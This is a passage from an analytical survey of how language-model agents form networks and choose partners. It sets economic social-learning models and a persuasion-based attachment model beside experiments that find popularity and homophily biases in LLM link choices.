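When information can pass through intermediaries, Galeotti and Goyal find equilibria centred on a connector. This hub links those who gather information to those who need it, and need not gather any itself. Agent 4 comes close to this role when the group finds Alice's book in the attic, although it also contributes a fact of its own.

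People rely on others more when links are cheaper. *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks* (Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2015) reports that when the relative cost of linking falls, networks become denser and members gather less information in total, yet each member's access to information hardly changes and welfare rises. If the same holds for language-model agents, falling token prices would lead them to search less and ask more, which would save money as long as the answers are right. Galeotti and Goyal assume that nobody has an interest in misleading others, and their model allows for scarce information but not for false information.

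### Familiar sources and expert sources

An opinion reflects its holder's outlook as well as the evidence. A reviewer who calls a candidate "excellent" may use the word for one candidate in three or one in a hundred, and a reader who doesn't know which learns little. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) models whom people consult when they don't know one another's outlooks.

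Each round brings a new question. Every member receives private evidence on it, forms an opinion, and picks one other member whose opinion to observe. The precision of member *j*'s evidence, π_j, is its expertise. It varies from round to round, and everyone can see it. Nobody can see anyone else's outlook, which stays the same throughout. The noise in what *i* learns from *j* is

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{\pi_j} + \frac{1}{\pi_j^2\, v_{ij}}$$

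where v_ij measures how precisely *i* knows *j*'s outlook. The first term is the error in *j*'s evidence, and the second comes from *i*'s difficulty in interpreting *j*. Member *i* consults whoever has the lowest γ. Suppose expertise ranges from 1 to 2. A source with the minimum expertise and a perfectly familiar outlook has a noise of 1. A stranger with the maximum expertise and v = 0.2 has a noise of 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, so *i* does better to consult the weaker source.

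Each consultation also reveals something about the source's outlook, which raises v_ij and makes the same source more attractive next time. In the following example, an agent with an expertise of 1 starts out equally unfamiliar with agents A and B:

| Round | Expertise of A and B | Familiarity (v) with A and B | Noise from A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 and 1.5 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 1.75 and 2.89 | A |
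| 2 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 0.45 and 0.20 | 1.65 and 1.75 | A |

In the second round B knows more, but the agent consults A again, which raises its familiarity with A to 0.83. Once that familiarity passes 1.33, A at its least informed is a better source than B at its best informed, and the agent never consults B again. One to three more consultations with A would be enough to pass 1.33, unless the agent consults B in the meantime. A gained its lead because it happened to have better evidence on a single question.

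Whether a group gets stuck like this depends on how well its members understand one another at the start. For expertise between 1 and 2, Sethi and Yildiz's conditions imply that everyone eventually consults the best-informed member on each question if this initial understanding is above 0.5. If it is below about 0.07, everyone always stays with the first source they chose, so whoever knew most about the first question becomes the permanent opinion leader. Between these values, the outcome depends on chance. At some starting values the group can split into closed circles, because two members who consult the same source learn different amounts about it. The better-informed observer can infer more of the source's evidence, and therefore more of its outlook.

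Lock-in also leaves most of a large group unheard. A little-known member attracts attention only in a round when it is much better informed than every familiar source, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of familiar sources grows. Below the 0.5 threshold, each member therefore tends to end up consulting only a small set of experts, even in a very large population.

Language-model agents can develop such attachments only if they remember their partners. An orchestrator that reads the agent cards afresh for every task has no familiar provider to return to, whereas an agent whose memory keeps its most frequent contacts might well become attached to them. The model also suggests a reason for homophily. If agents interpret the output of their own underlying language model more easily, they learn more from agents that share it, even when those agents have worse evidence. Sethi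 and Yildiz derive a similar result for human specialists, who tend to consult experts from their own field on cases outside it.

### Repetition and the wisdom of a network

A group's beliefs depend on how its members combine what they hear, as well as on whom they consult. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) studies people who fail to allow for repetition in the information they receive, a failure the paper calls persuasion bias. When agents 2 and 4 repeat agent 1's claim that the book is in the drawer, a reader with persuasion bias counts three witnesses instead of one. DeMarzo and colleagues show that members of such a group gain influence from being well connected as well as from being accurate.

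Repetition does not always lead a group astray. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, work out when a group with this bias finds the truth anyway. They use the DeGroot model, in which each member starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of some quantity. In every round, each member replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it reads, which may include its own:

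$$p(t) = T\,p(t-1)$$

The list p(t) holds everyone's estimates after round *t*, and T_ij is the weight that *i* places on *j*. Each member's weights add up to 1 and never change, so a member gives an echo of its own view as much credit as fresh news. If every member can reach every other through the links, and the estimates do not swing back and forth for ever, the group converges on a consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and a member's weight in it is its influence, s_i:

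$$s_i = \sum_j s_j\, T_{ji}$$

A member is influential if influential members place weight on it. Golub and Jackson prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero.

Take a star of 100 agents. Each of the 99 leaves puts half its weight on the hub and half on itself, while the hub weighs all 100 agents equally, itself included. The hub's influence, s, then satisfies

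$$s = 0.01\,s + 0.5\,(1 - s)$$

which gives s = 0.5/1.49, or about 0.34. Each leaf has an influence of about 0.0067. If all the starting estimates are equally accurate, the variance of the consensus is the sum of the squared influences times the variance of one estimate. The sum here is 0.117, so the group is as accurate as an equal average of 1/0.117, or about 8.5, independent opinions. Its other 91 or so opinions are in effect wasted, even though the hub listens to everyone equally. A tenfold increase in the number of agents would raise the figure only to about 9. Reducing the weight that leaves put on the hub works much better. With a tenth instead of a half, the original 100 agents would be worth about 60 independent opinions.

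A dominant hub does no harm if it is accurate enough. The hub in this example has 50 times the influence of a leaf. The best weight for an independent estimate is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its error variance, so the star is ideal if the hub's error variance is one fiftieth of a leaf's. If the hub is only twice as precise as a leaf, it has far too much influence. Judging a network therefore requires knowing how much more accurate the prominent agents are than the others.

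Prominence, the share of link weight, can also be a poor guide to influence. Golub and Jackson describe a line of agents in which each puts most of its weight on the one before it and a little on the one after it, while the first puts most of its weight on itself. If "most" means 90%, the first agent ends up with about 89% of the influence in a long line, although only one other agent reads it. They show that a crowd is guaranteed to be wise if small groups neither receive vastly more attention than they pay to others nor confine their own attention to a narrow part of the population.

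The DeGroot model assumes that everyone starts with an estimate, but three of the four agents looking for Alice's book would start by answering "don't know". *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) adapts the model to such cases. The weight of an informed member's evidence then depends roughly on how many members are closer to that member than to any other informed member, with well-connected members counting for more. Networks that meet Golub and Jackson's condition for wisdom can then fail, because the consensus may reflect only a fraction of the evidence.

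Voting does not remove the problem either. *Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016) finds that when experts give truthful recommendations to uninformed voters, the group can still decide badly if one expert has a somewhat larger audience than the rest. For example, if three experts vote and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If three more voters join and all follow the same expert, that expert controls four of the six votes, and the group is right only 70% of the time.

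Experiments with people support parts of this theory. In *Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition*, subjects could pay to see the decisions of earlier subjects. A small charge improved decisions, as the theory predicts. But subjects also tended to conform and to follow the crowd in choosing whom to observe, and their predictions often became less accurate when they formed links. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, found that people gained influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. In the DeGroot star, by contrast, the hub would gain influence by listening less.

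### Where language-model agents may differ

Economic models usually assume that members know what a link is worth to them. In the connections model, everyone knows δ and c, and in Sethi and Yildiz's model, everyone can see who has the best evidence on each question. An agent that reads a pitch or an agent card has to guess the link's value from words that the candidate or its owner chose. The cost is also uncertain, because a language model bears none for tokens unless a prompt, a budget or a training reward imposes one. The equilibria above depend on members comparing costs with benefits, and an agent that bears no cost has no reason to do so.

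Stability requires consistent preferences. If an agent prefers A to B under one wording of the prompt but B to A under another, a network may never settle, or may settle for reasons unrelated to A or B. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models could magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects changed nonlinearly with group size. A developer who measures an agent's preferences in isolation may therefore learn little about how it will choose in a group.

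Training can also make it hard for an agent to hold a position. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, simulate coalition negotiations between political parties. They report that the usual training on human feedback biases models towards neutrality and helpfulness, which keeps them from sustaining partisan behaviour. To give agents firmer commitments, they trained the models further and supplied them with retrieved facts. Developers may therefore have to build in preferences that are stable enough for the theory to apply.

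Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply stability analysis to language-model agents. Earlier work had mostly examined two-player games, whereas they study how larger numbers of agents sort themselves into groups and whether this process can be guaranteed to converge. A division into groups is stable if no agent would rather move or, in stricter versions, if no set of agents would rather leave together. As with pairwise stability, this does not imply that the agents are accurate. Agents that all prefer confident partners could form a stable coalition around a confident agent that is wrong.

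A designer can also collect the agents' preferences and let a program assign the partners. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares this approach with free negotiation in markets where each participant gets one partner or place. One mechanism it tests is deferred acceptance, in which participants on one side apply to their first choice, and those on the other side provisionally keep the applicant they prefer and reject the rest. Rejected applicants then try their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the result is stable, meaning that no two participants prefer each other to the partners they have.

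The mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient outcomes than free negotiation. Agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But incentives did not fully explain their honesty, because agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, a mechanism in which nobody can gain by lying, than under a modified version of deferred acceptance that lacks this guarantee. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that matching theory is a useful but incomplete guide for such markets.

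Their result supports central assignment when each agent can have only one partner. It applies less directly to consultation, where a thousand agents can read the same source. One-to-one matching prevents hubs and so avoids the main danger in networks that agents choose for themselves. A designer could limit hubs by capping the number of agents that may read any one source, but the cap would keep some agents away from a source even when it is the best one.

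The assumption of independent errors is probably the most fragile. Agents that run on the same model share its training data and blind spots, so several may make the same mistake even without communicating. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, an equally weighted average of 100 agents is equivalent to only about 2.0 independent opinions, and the star is equivalent to about 1.8. Rearranging the links then gains almost nothing, but adding agents that make different mistakes could help considerably.

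## A mathematical model of links won by persuasion

The economic models assume that members know what a link is worth to them. Zhang and Krishnamurthy instead measure how much weight language models grant, on average, after they read a pitch. Their model uses this measurement to predict what share of the network's attention each of two types of agent, R and B (Explainers and Verifiers, for example), ends up with after many steps. It does not follow individual agents.

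### From single grants to shares of attention

Each step of the pitch protocol adds one unit of weight in each of *d* = 3 dimensions, so after *t* steps each dimension holds *t* units. The outgoing prominence of type R, θ_out, lists the share of each dimension's weight that is on links starting at R agents. Its incoming prominence, θ_in, lists the shares on links ending at R agents. Θ stands for both lists.

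Let Δ be R's share of the weight that the next step adds. The new prominence is then an average of the old weight and the new:

$$\Theta^{t+1} = \frac{t\,\Theta^t + \Delta^{t+1}}{t+1} = \Theta^t + \frac{1}{t+1}\left(\Delta^{t+1} - \Theta^t\right)$$

The second step can move a share by up to 50 percentage points, but the hundredth can move it by only one.

Δ depends partly on which agents meet. In symbols, the probability that the administrator program draws a source of type R is

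$$\pi_{src,R} = \frac{\lVert D_{out}(R)\rVert + \xi N(R)}{\lVert D_{out}\rVert + \xi N}$$

D_out(R) is R's outgoing weight and D_out that of the whole network, both summed over the three dimensions. N(R) and N count the agents. The smoothing constants, ξ for sources and δ for targets, are both 1.5 by default. A new agent joins with probability *p* + *q* = 0.5 per step and is of type R with probability *r* = 0.5, so in the long run there are 0.5 agents for every step, half of them R. If R holds the same share θ in all three dimensions, its exposure becomes

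$$\pi = \frac{3\theta + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.5}{3 + 0.5 \times 1.5} = 0.8\,\theta + 0.1$$

A type with 70% of the outgoing weight thus supplies 66% of the candidate sources.

The rest of Δ depends on what the targets grant. Let μ_ab be the mean weight that a target of type *a* gives a source of type *b*. Zhang and Krishnamurthy average over the three kinds of event to get F, the expected value of Δ:

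$$F_{out} = p\,r\,[\pi_{tgt,R}\,\mu_{RR} + \pi_{tgt,B}\,\mu_{BR}] + q\,\pi_{src,R}\,[r\,\mu_{RR} + (1-r)\,\mu_{BR}] + (1-p-q)\,\pi_{src,R}\,[\pi_{tgt,R}\,\mu_{RR} + \pi_{tgt,B}\,\mu_{BR}]$$

$$F_{in} = p\,\pi_{tgt,R}\,[r\,\mu_{RR} + (1-r)\,\mu_{RB}] + q\,r\,[\pi_{src,R}\,\mu_{RR} + \pi_{src,B}\,\mu_{RB}] + (1-p-q)\,\pi_{tgt,R}\,[\pi_{src,R}\,\mu_{RR} + \pi_{src,B}\,\mu_{RB}]$$

In each line, the first term covers a newcomer pitching to existing agents, the second covers existing agents pitching to a newcomer, and the third covers pitches among existing agents.

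Because the steps shrink, chance differences between Δ and F average out, and the shares follow a differential equation:

$$\frac{d\Theta}{ds} = F(\Theta) - \Theta, \qquad s = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t} \approx \ln t + 0.58$$

They stop moving where Θ* = F(Θ*), which means that R's share of new weight equals its share of existing weight. The variable *s* measures time in the model and advances more slowly with each step as the network grows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that it advances roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it increases about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

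### A small advantage, worked through

Suppose that every target grants R sources 1.5 times as much as B sources in all three dimensions, whatever the target's own type, and that nobody refuses. All other settings are the defaults.

When a newcomer pitches, it has no rivals, so its persuasive advantage cancels out. The newcomer is type R half the time, so R's expected share from these events is 0.5.

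In the other two kinds of event, three sources compete. If *k* of them are of type R, R's share of the new weight is 1.5*k* / (1.5*k* + 3 − *k*):

| R sources among the three | R's share of the weight | Probability if exposure is 50% | Probability if exposure is 59.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.429 | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 0.750 | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 21.1% |

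Write G(π) for the average share when each source is of type R with probability π. These events make up 75% of the total, so

$$F_{out}(\theta) = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75\,G(0.8\,\theta + 0.1)$$

If the program held exposure at 50%, G would be 0.567 and R's outgoing share would settle at 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.567 = 0.550. Under the actual rule, a share of 55% raises exposure to 54%, which raises the share again. Repeated substitution gives 0.500, 0.550, 0.580, 0.597, 0.607 and so on, converging to 0.619, or about 62%. At that share, exposure is 0.8 × 0.619 + 0.1 = 0.596 and G is 0.659, so the next share is 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.659 = 0.619 again.

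With equal grants, G(π) equals π and the share settles at 50%, as it should. The newcomers' contribution also matches an older model on which this one builds. *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2021) studied the same three events with simple links instead of weights. In its equations, newcomers that acquire a reader add exactly *p* × *r* to the outgoing share of type R, which is the 0.125 above.

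Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that averaging before normalising generally gives a different result from normalising before averaging. The published formulas treat the μ values as constants, but a normalised grant depends on the other sources in the event. A reader who rebuilt the model by applying the factor of 1.5 to the average mix of sources and then normalising would get 72% instead of 62%.

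The number of pitches per event matters for the same reason. With one pitch per event, no source would face a rival, and R would stay at 50% however persuasive it was. With very many pitches per event, R would reach about 67%.

The average path approaches 62% slowly. If I start the equations with the four founding agents, it reaches only about 60% after 100 steps, the length of a standard run. Close to equilibrium, the total number of steps must grow about fivefold to halve the remaining gap. About a third of an accidental lead at step 10 would remain at step 100. A single run of 100 steps can therefore look quite different from the long-run prediction.

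### The influence ratio and the glass ceiling

A type may have many outgoing links simply because it takes part in many exchanges. To allow for this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy divide the weight a type sends by the weight it receives:

$$I(R) = \frac{\lVert D_{out}(R)\rVert}{\lVert D_{in}(R)\rVert}$$

In the example, grants do not depend on the target's type, so each type receives 50% of the incoming weight. R's influence ratio is then 0.619 / 0.5 = 1.24 and B's is 0.76.

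A type can have more influence by this ratio even when agents read it less. For example, a type with 30% of the outgoing weight and 20% of the incoming weight has a ratio of 1.5. The other type, with 70% and 80%, has a ratio of 0.875, although it supplies most of what agents read. An agent can also raise its ratio by receiving less, even if it gains no readers.

In sociology, a glass ceiling is a barrier that keeps a group out of senior positions despite its qualifications. Zhang and Krishnamurthy define an average and a tail form. Type B faces an average glass ceiling if I(B)/I(R) stays far below 1 in the long run. They set no figure for "far below", but Krishnamurthy and colleagues add one, a level η between 0 and 1:

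$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{I^t(B)}{I^t(R)} \le \eta$$

The example's ratio is 0.61 with feedback and 0.82 with equal exposure, so at η = 0.7 the same preference among targets produces a glass ceiling only with feedback. Judging whether B deserved more attention requires a separate measure of capability, and the term "glass ceiling" fits only if B is at least as capable as R.

The tail form concerns the few most influential agents. It holds if there is some threshold γ for which

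$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(I^t(i) > \gamma \mid i \in B)}{\Pr(I^t(i) > \gamma \mid i \in R)} = 0$$

so that B agents all but vanish from the group above γ. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) already used a threshold of this kind. Nettasinghe and colleagues instead let the threshold itself go to infinity after the network has grown, and count agents with at least that many outgoing links relative to those with that many incoming links.

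An agent that joins by pitching has outgoing weight but no incoming weight, so its ratio exceeds any threshold (or is undefined) until another agent pitches to it. New agents of both types keep arriving this way. If they are counted, B agents never vanish from the group above a fixed γ, and the tail condition fails even when B is at a clear disadvantage.

In the 2021 model, an agent's chance of being selected grows with its own number of links. Nettasinghe and colleagues prove that this leads to power-law distributions, in which a few agents hold very many links. In the pitch protocol, by contrast, preferential attachment operates only between types, and the leading individuals may owe much of their position to having joined early.

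### Whether the shares must settle

Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that prominence converges to a unique equilibrium with probability 1, given three assumptions:

1. No step adds more than one unit to any share. Normalisation guarantees this.
2. The expected change depends on the network's history only through the current shares. This is plausible for their agents, because the published prompts contain no record of past dealings. It would be doubtful for agents that remember who misled them.
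3. The differential equation has one equilibrium, and every path leads to it.

The third assumption contains much of the conclusion. What the theorem adds is that the random network follows the smooth equation. To support the assumption, the paper offers a sufficient condition, namely that F is a contraction: it brings any two starting points closer together. If no mean weight exceeds μ̄ and the two smoothing constants are equal, as they are by default, the condition simplifies to

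$$\frac{2d\,\bar\mu}{d + (p+q)\,\delta} < 1$$

At the defaults, the left side is 6 μ̄ / 3.75, or 1.6 μ̄. The largest mean weight must therefore be below 0.625.

Unit-mass normalisation rules that out. In the sum of the expected weights that go to R and to B, the coefficients on the four μ values are the probabilities of the four pairings, so they add up to 1. The sum itself must also equal 1, because each step adds one unit. The weighted average of the μ values is therefore 1, so the largest is at least 1 and the left side is at least 1.6. Measuring μ per pitch instead of per step does not help. The average would fall to a third, but F and the bound would both need a factor of three for the three pitches.

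The condition can hold only if the smoothing constant exceeds 6, which means prominence determines less than half of exposure. In the worked example, a smoothing constant of 6 would lower R's share from 62% to 58%. Nettasinghe and colleagues similarly prove convergence only for smoothing above some positive value.

In the worked example, a change of one point in R's share alters F by at most 0.73 points, so the shares converge at the default settings. The published bound is too loose to show this, but it is only a sufficient condition, so failing it does not rule out convergence. The outgoing share has a single equilibrium for any constant ratio between the two types' grants, because F then rises along a curve that crosses the line F = θ only once.

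Under other assumptions, the model could have more than one stable outcome. If targets granted 1.5 times as much to whichever type was already ahead, there would be two, with R at 62% or at 38%. Early luck would decide between them, much as the first question decides who becomes the permanent opinion leader in Sethi and Yildiz's model. The pitch protocol does not show targets who is prominent, but a list that showed each candidate's number of readers might produce this result.

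Four months after the first paper, Krishnamurthy and colleagues explicitly assume contraction and explain that it limits the feedback from present prominence to future weight. They also say that contraction does not follow from the formula for individual grants, although the first paper had presented that formula as enough to secure the result.

Where the equilibrium exists, it reflects the exposure rule as well as persuasion. In the example, R ends up 12 points above parity, with 5 points coming from the targets' preference and 7 from the exposure rule. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare their networks with an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every possible link is equally likely to form. That graph lacks growth, unequal exposure and choice, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Running the same agents with equal exposure would separate them.

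### Where the average grants come from

To predict grants, Zhang and Krishnamurthy borrow the form of attention, the operation by which a language model decides how much each earlier word should affect its next computation. A target *v* has a query, a list of numbers for what it needs. A source *u* has a key, for what it offers, and a value, for how much weight it might attract in each dimension. The predicted grant is

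$$w(u,v) = \left[\frac{q_v \cdot k_u}{\sqrt{m}}\; z_u\right]_+, \qquad q_v = Q\,x_v,\quad k_u = K\,x_u,\quad z_u = V\,x_u$$

Here x_u and x_v are the two agents' contexts, *m* = 32 is the length of the query and key, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. If the match between query and key is 0.5 and the value is (0.8, 0.6, −0.2), the grant is (0.4, 0.3, 0). The formula scores each pair separately, whereas ordinary attention would make all the sources compete for a fixed total at this stage. Here the sources compete only when the program normalises the event.

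A small separate model turns each context into 384 numbers. The inputs also include six numbers for the source's current communication status, so predicted grants can depend on prominence. Each type has its own matrices Q, K and V, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy fit by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual grants. They then average the predictions for each pairing of types on held-out data to get the μ values.

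The formula is best read as a statistical approximation. Its matrices are fitted to how GPT's and Gemini's grants vary with the text, not taken from inside the models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the formula mechanistic because language models compute attention internally, but they also call it a surrogate and note that its convergence does not establish convergence of the real network. The formula may not be needed for the long-run prediction, because only the average for each pairing enters the equation, and that could be calculated directly from the observed grants.

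### How closely the predictions match

Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare the predicted path with the average of 50 simulations of 100 steps each, on question-answering tasks:

| Model pair | Mean squared relative error | Mean absolute relative error | Residual test, mean *p*-value | Largest autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 9.9% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 13.2% | 11.0% | 0.46 | 0.11 |

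The first error column averages the squared errors, and its square root is 32% for the GPT pair and 36% for the Gemini pair. The second gives the typical error, which is about a tenth of the actual share. Some errors must therefore be several times larger than the typical one.

An error of a tenth is small enough to identify which type leads when the gap is wide, but too large to determine how much feedback contributes. On a share of 62%, a tenth is about 6 points, nearly the whole difference between the examples with feedback and with equal exposure. The table also gives no simpler forecast for comparison, such as a constant share.

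The last two columns concern the residuals, the differences between prediction and outcome. If the model has captured the dynamics, the residuals should show no pattern over time. The Ljung–Box test checks for correlation between residuals up to ten steps apart, and a *p*-value above 0.10 means there is no clear evidence of any. The largest autocorrelation is also below 0.20, the benchmark that Zhang and Krishnamurthy suggest for runs of this length.

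These results are hard to reconcile with the definition of prominence. A cumulative share can change by at most about two percentage points between steps 50 and 51, and the prediction changes smoothly, so each residual should be close to the one before it. I would expect an autocorrelation much nearer 1 than 0.13. Values this low would be more typical of errors in the weight added at each step than of errors in the accumulated share. Unless the tests used the per-step errors, they provide little support for the model.

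Each pair in the table consists of a larger or newer model and a smaller or older one. The paper finds its glass ceilings among agents that differ in their prompted roles, but it reports no such fit for those agents.

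## Experiments in which models pick partners from a list

Zhang and Krishnamurthy's model takes the targets' preferences as given, so it cannot explain why a target prefers one source to another. To study this, researchers have mostly used the simplest protocol, in which a model picks from a list. In most of these experiments, each choice is a separate request to a model that has no record of earlier choices, and software adds the chosen links to the network.

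In the experiments from 2023 to 2025, models chose friends on a social network, because the researchers wanted to know whether language models could stand in for people in simulations. In 2026, researchers began testing whom an agent would choose to work with and whether it picks the more accurate partner.

### Popular candidates

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to grow a network of about 2,000 members. Members joined one at a time. Each newcomer saw a shuffled list of the existing members, showing each one's random three-character name and number of links, and had to connect to a fixed number of them.

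GPT-3.5-turbo turned out to prefer certain strings of letters. To separate this from a preference for popular members, De Marzo and colleagues reshuffled the names at every step in some runs and hid the link counts in others:

| | Link counts shown | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names stay the same | A handful of members hold nearly all the links | Links are spread unevenly, and some latecomers become very popular |
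| Names reshuffled | A few hubs and many members with few links, as on real social networks | Close to a random network |

A registry that lists agents under fixed names could therefore give some of them a lasting lead because of their spelling.

With reshuffled names and visible link counts, the share of members with *k* links fell roughly as *k* to the power −1.93, so members with 20 links were about a quarter as common as members with 10. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a member's chance of gaining a link was proportional to the number it already had. Barabási and Albert's model follows exactly that rule, but its exponent is −3 and its most-linked members have fewer links. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference may therefore have been somewhat stronger than proportional.

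Papachristou and Yuan tested GPT-3.5 and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on networks of 200 members. All four favoured well-connected candidates, though GPT-3.5 did so the least. The networks became star-shaped when the list gave only each candidate's number of links, but links were less concentrated when it named each candidate's contacts.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million choices from four small models released in 2024 and 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. In one set of runs, the networks grew to 1,500 members, and each newcomer saw a list of 10 or 50 randomly drawn members that gave only their link counts. When the list had 50 members, the links were distributed almost as if every newcomer had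 chosen the best-connected members on it.

As Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out, the models may have relied on link counts because they had no other information to use. A list with an irrelevant number in place of the link count would show whether the models choose partners for their popularity or just pick the highest number, but none of the three teams reports such a control.

### Similar candidates

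Papachristou and Yuan also tested triadic closure. They started with 50 members in two equal clusters, linking half the pairs inside each cluster and a tenth of the pairs across clusters. Each member then saw which contacts it shared with every candidate. More than half of the new links fell inside a cluster, compared with about 35% expected from random choice, since most unlinked pairs were across clusters.

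To test homophily, Papachristou and Yuan gave each of 50 members one of three hobbies, one of three favourite colours and one of three locations, and had each choose up to five others. Every model preferred candidates that matched on these attributes. Favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby, though it has no obvious bearing on who would make a good friend. A lucky number between 0 and 9 had little effect. When the chosen candidate had to confirm the link, it always did.

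Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added one personal attribute at a time to their lists, such as "liberal" or "conservative", in networks of 350 members. They scored the results on the scale from Newman's review, which runs from 0 for random mixing to 1 for complete separation:

| Attribute shown | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
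| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert name politics and religion as the attributes that split the networks most. Politics clearly comes first, but age comes ahead of religion on this measure. The models can differ widely. Gender, for example, made almost no difference to Llama 4 Scout but a large difference to GPT-4o mini.

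Some preferences were one-sided. Male newcomers chose female members more often than female newcomers chose male members, and female members finished with an average of 7.37 links, compared with 4.51 for male members. Unlike De Marzo and colleagues, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not reshuffle the names, but a bias toward certain strings of letters would be very unlikely to produce scores near 1.

Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to choose friends from a list for 50 fictional Americans. The list gave each person's gender, age, race, religion and politics, in line with US statistics. In 30 networks from GPT-3.5 Turbo, friendships across party lines were 82% rarer than random choice would produce. In another 30, where the list also showed existing friendships,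 they were 66% rarer. In Twitter data, they were 47% rarer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no friendships across party lines. GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned politics in 86.7% of the reasons it gave for its choices, religion in 43.0% and gender in 7.3%.

When Chang and colleagues showed only one attribute, homophily on that attribute rose. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's scores all come from lists with a single attribute, so they probably overstate how much each attribute would matter in a list with several. Chang and colleagues also replaced all the demographic labels with a line of interests that the model had written for each person. Homophily fell but did not disappear, and it remained strongest for politics because interests such as "social justice" and "conservative politics" revealed people's political views.

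None of the four teams named the candidates' underlying models on the list, so these experiments leave out whether a candidate has the same underlying model as the agent choosing it, which is the kind of similarity that matters most in a network of agents.

### Partners for a task

An agent that needs help with a task has less reason to want a partner like itself. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Birds of a Feather* with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each trial, a host agent received one of 15 tasks and chose one partner from six candidates. Each candidate had a short profile based on the Big Five personality traits. Five profiles each stressed one trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced. The prompt described all six candidates as identical in model, capability, tools, knowledge, speed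 and cost. Their names and order changed at random.

In the first 150 trials, the host had no personality of its own. It chose the conscientious candidate in 68.7% of them, the open one in 22.0% and the neurotic one in 9.3%. It never chose the agreeable, extraverted or balanced candidate. The choice depended almost entirely on the type of task. The host chose the open candidate in all 30 trials with creative tasks, and the conscientious one in at least 90% of those that involved planning, solving problems or combining information. The choice was closer only on analytical tasks, where the conscientious candidate was chosen in 60.0% of trials and the neurotic one in 36.7%. Hosts that chose the neurotic candidate usually cited its vigilance. The overall 68.7% would have been lower if a larger share of the tasks had been creative.

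The candidates' profiles cast doubt on the declaration that all were equally capable. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", while the agreeable one is "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". Taken at face value, these descriptions gave a host good reason to prefer the conscientious candidate. Wang and colleagues think the hosts were wrong to neglect agreeable candidates, because agreeable human teams perform somewhat better. But the chosen partners never did the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the hosts chose well.

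In another 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities. It chose a candidate with the same personality in 25 trials (11.1%), compared with the 16.7% expected from random choice. The hosts with no personality are a better comparison, because they already favoured some candidates over others. If the new hosts had shared those preferences, they would have chosen a candidate with their own personality in 45 trials (20%).

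| Host's personality (45 trials each) | Own kind, if hosts ignored their personality | Own kind, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the conscientious hosts, which chose the conscientious candidate 13 times instead of about 31. They picked the neurotic candidate in 35.6% of trials and the open one in 33.3%, usually on the grounds that it would supply what they lacked.

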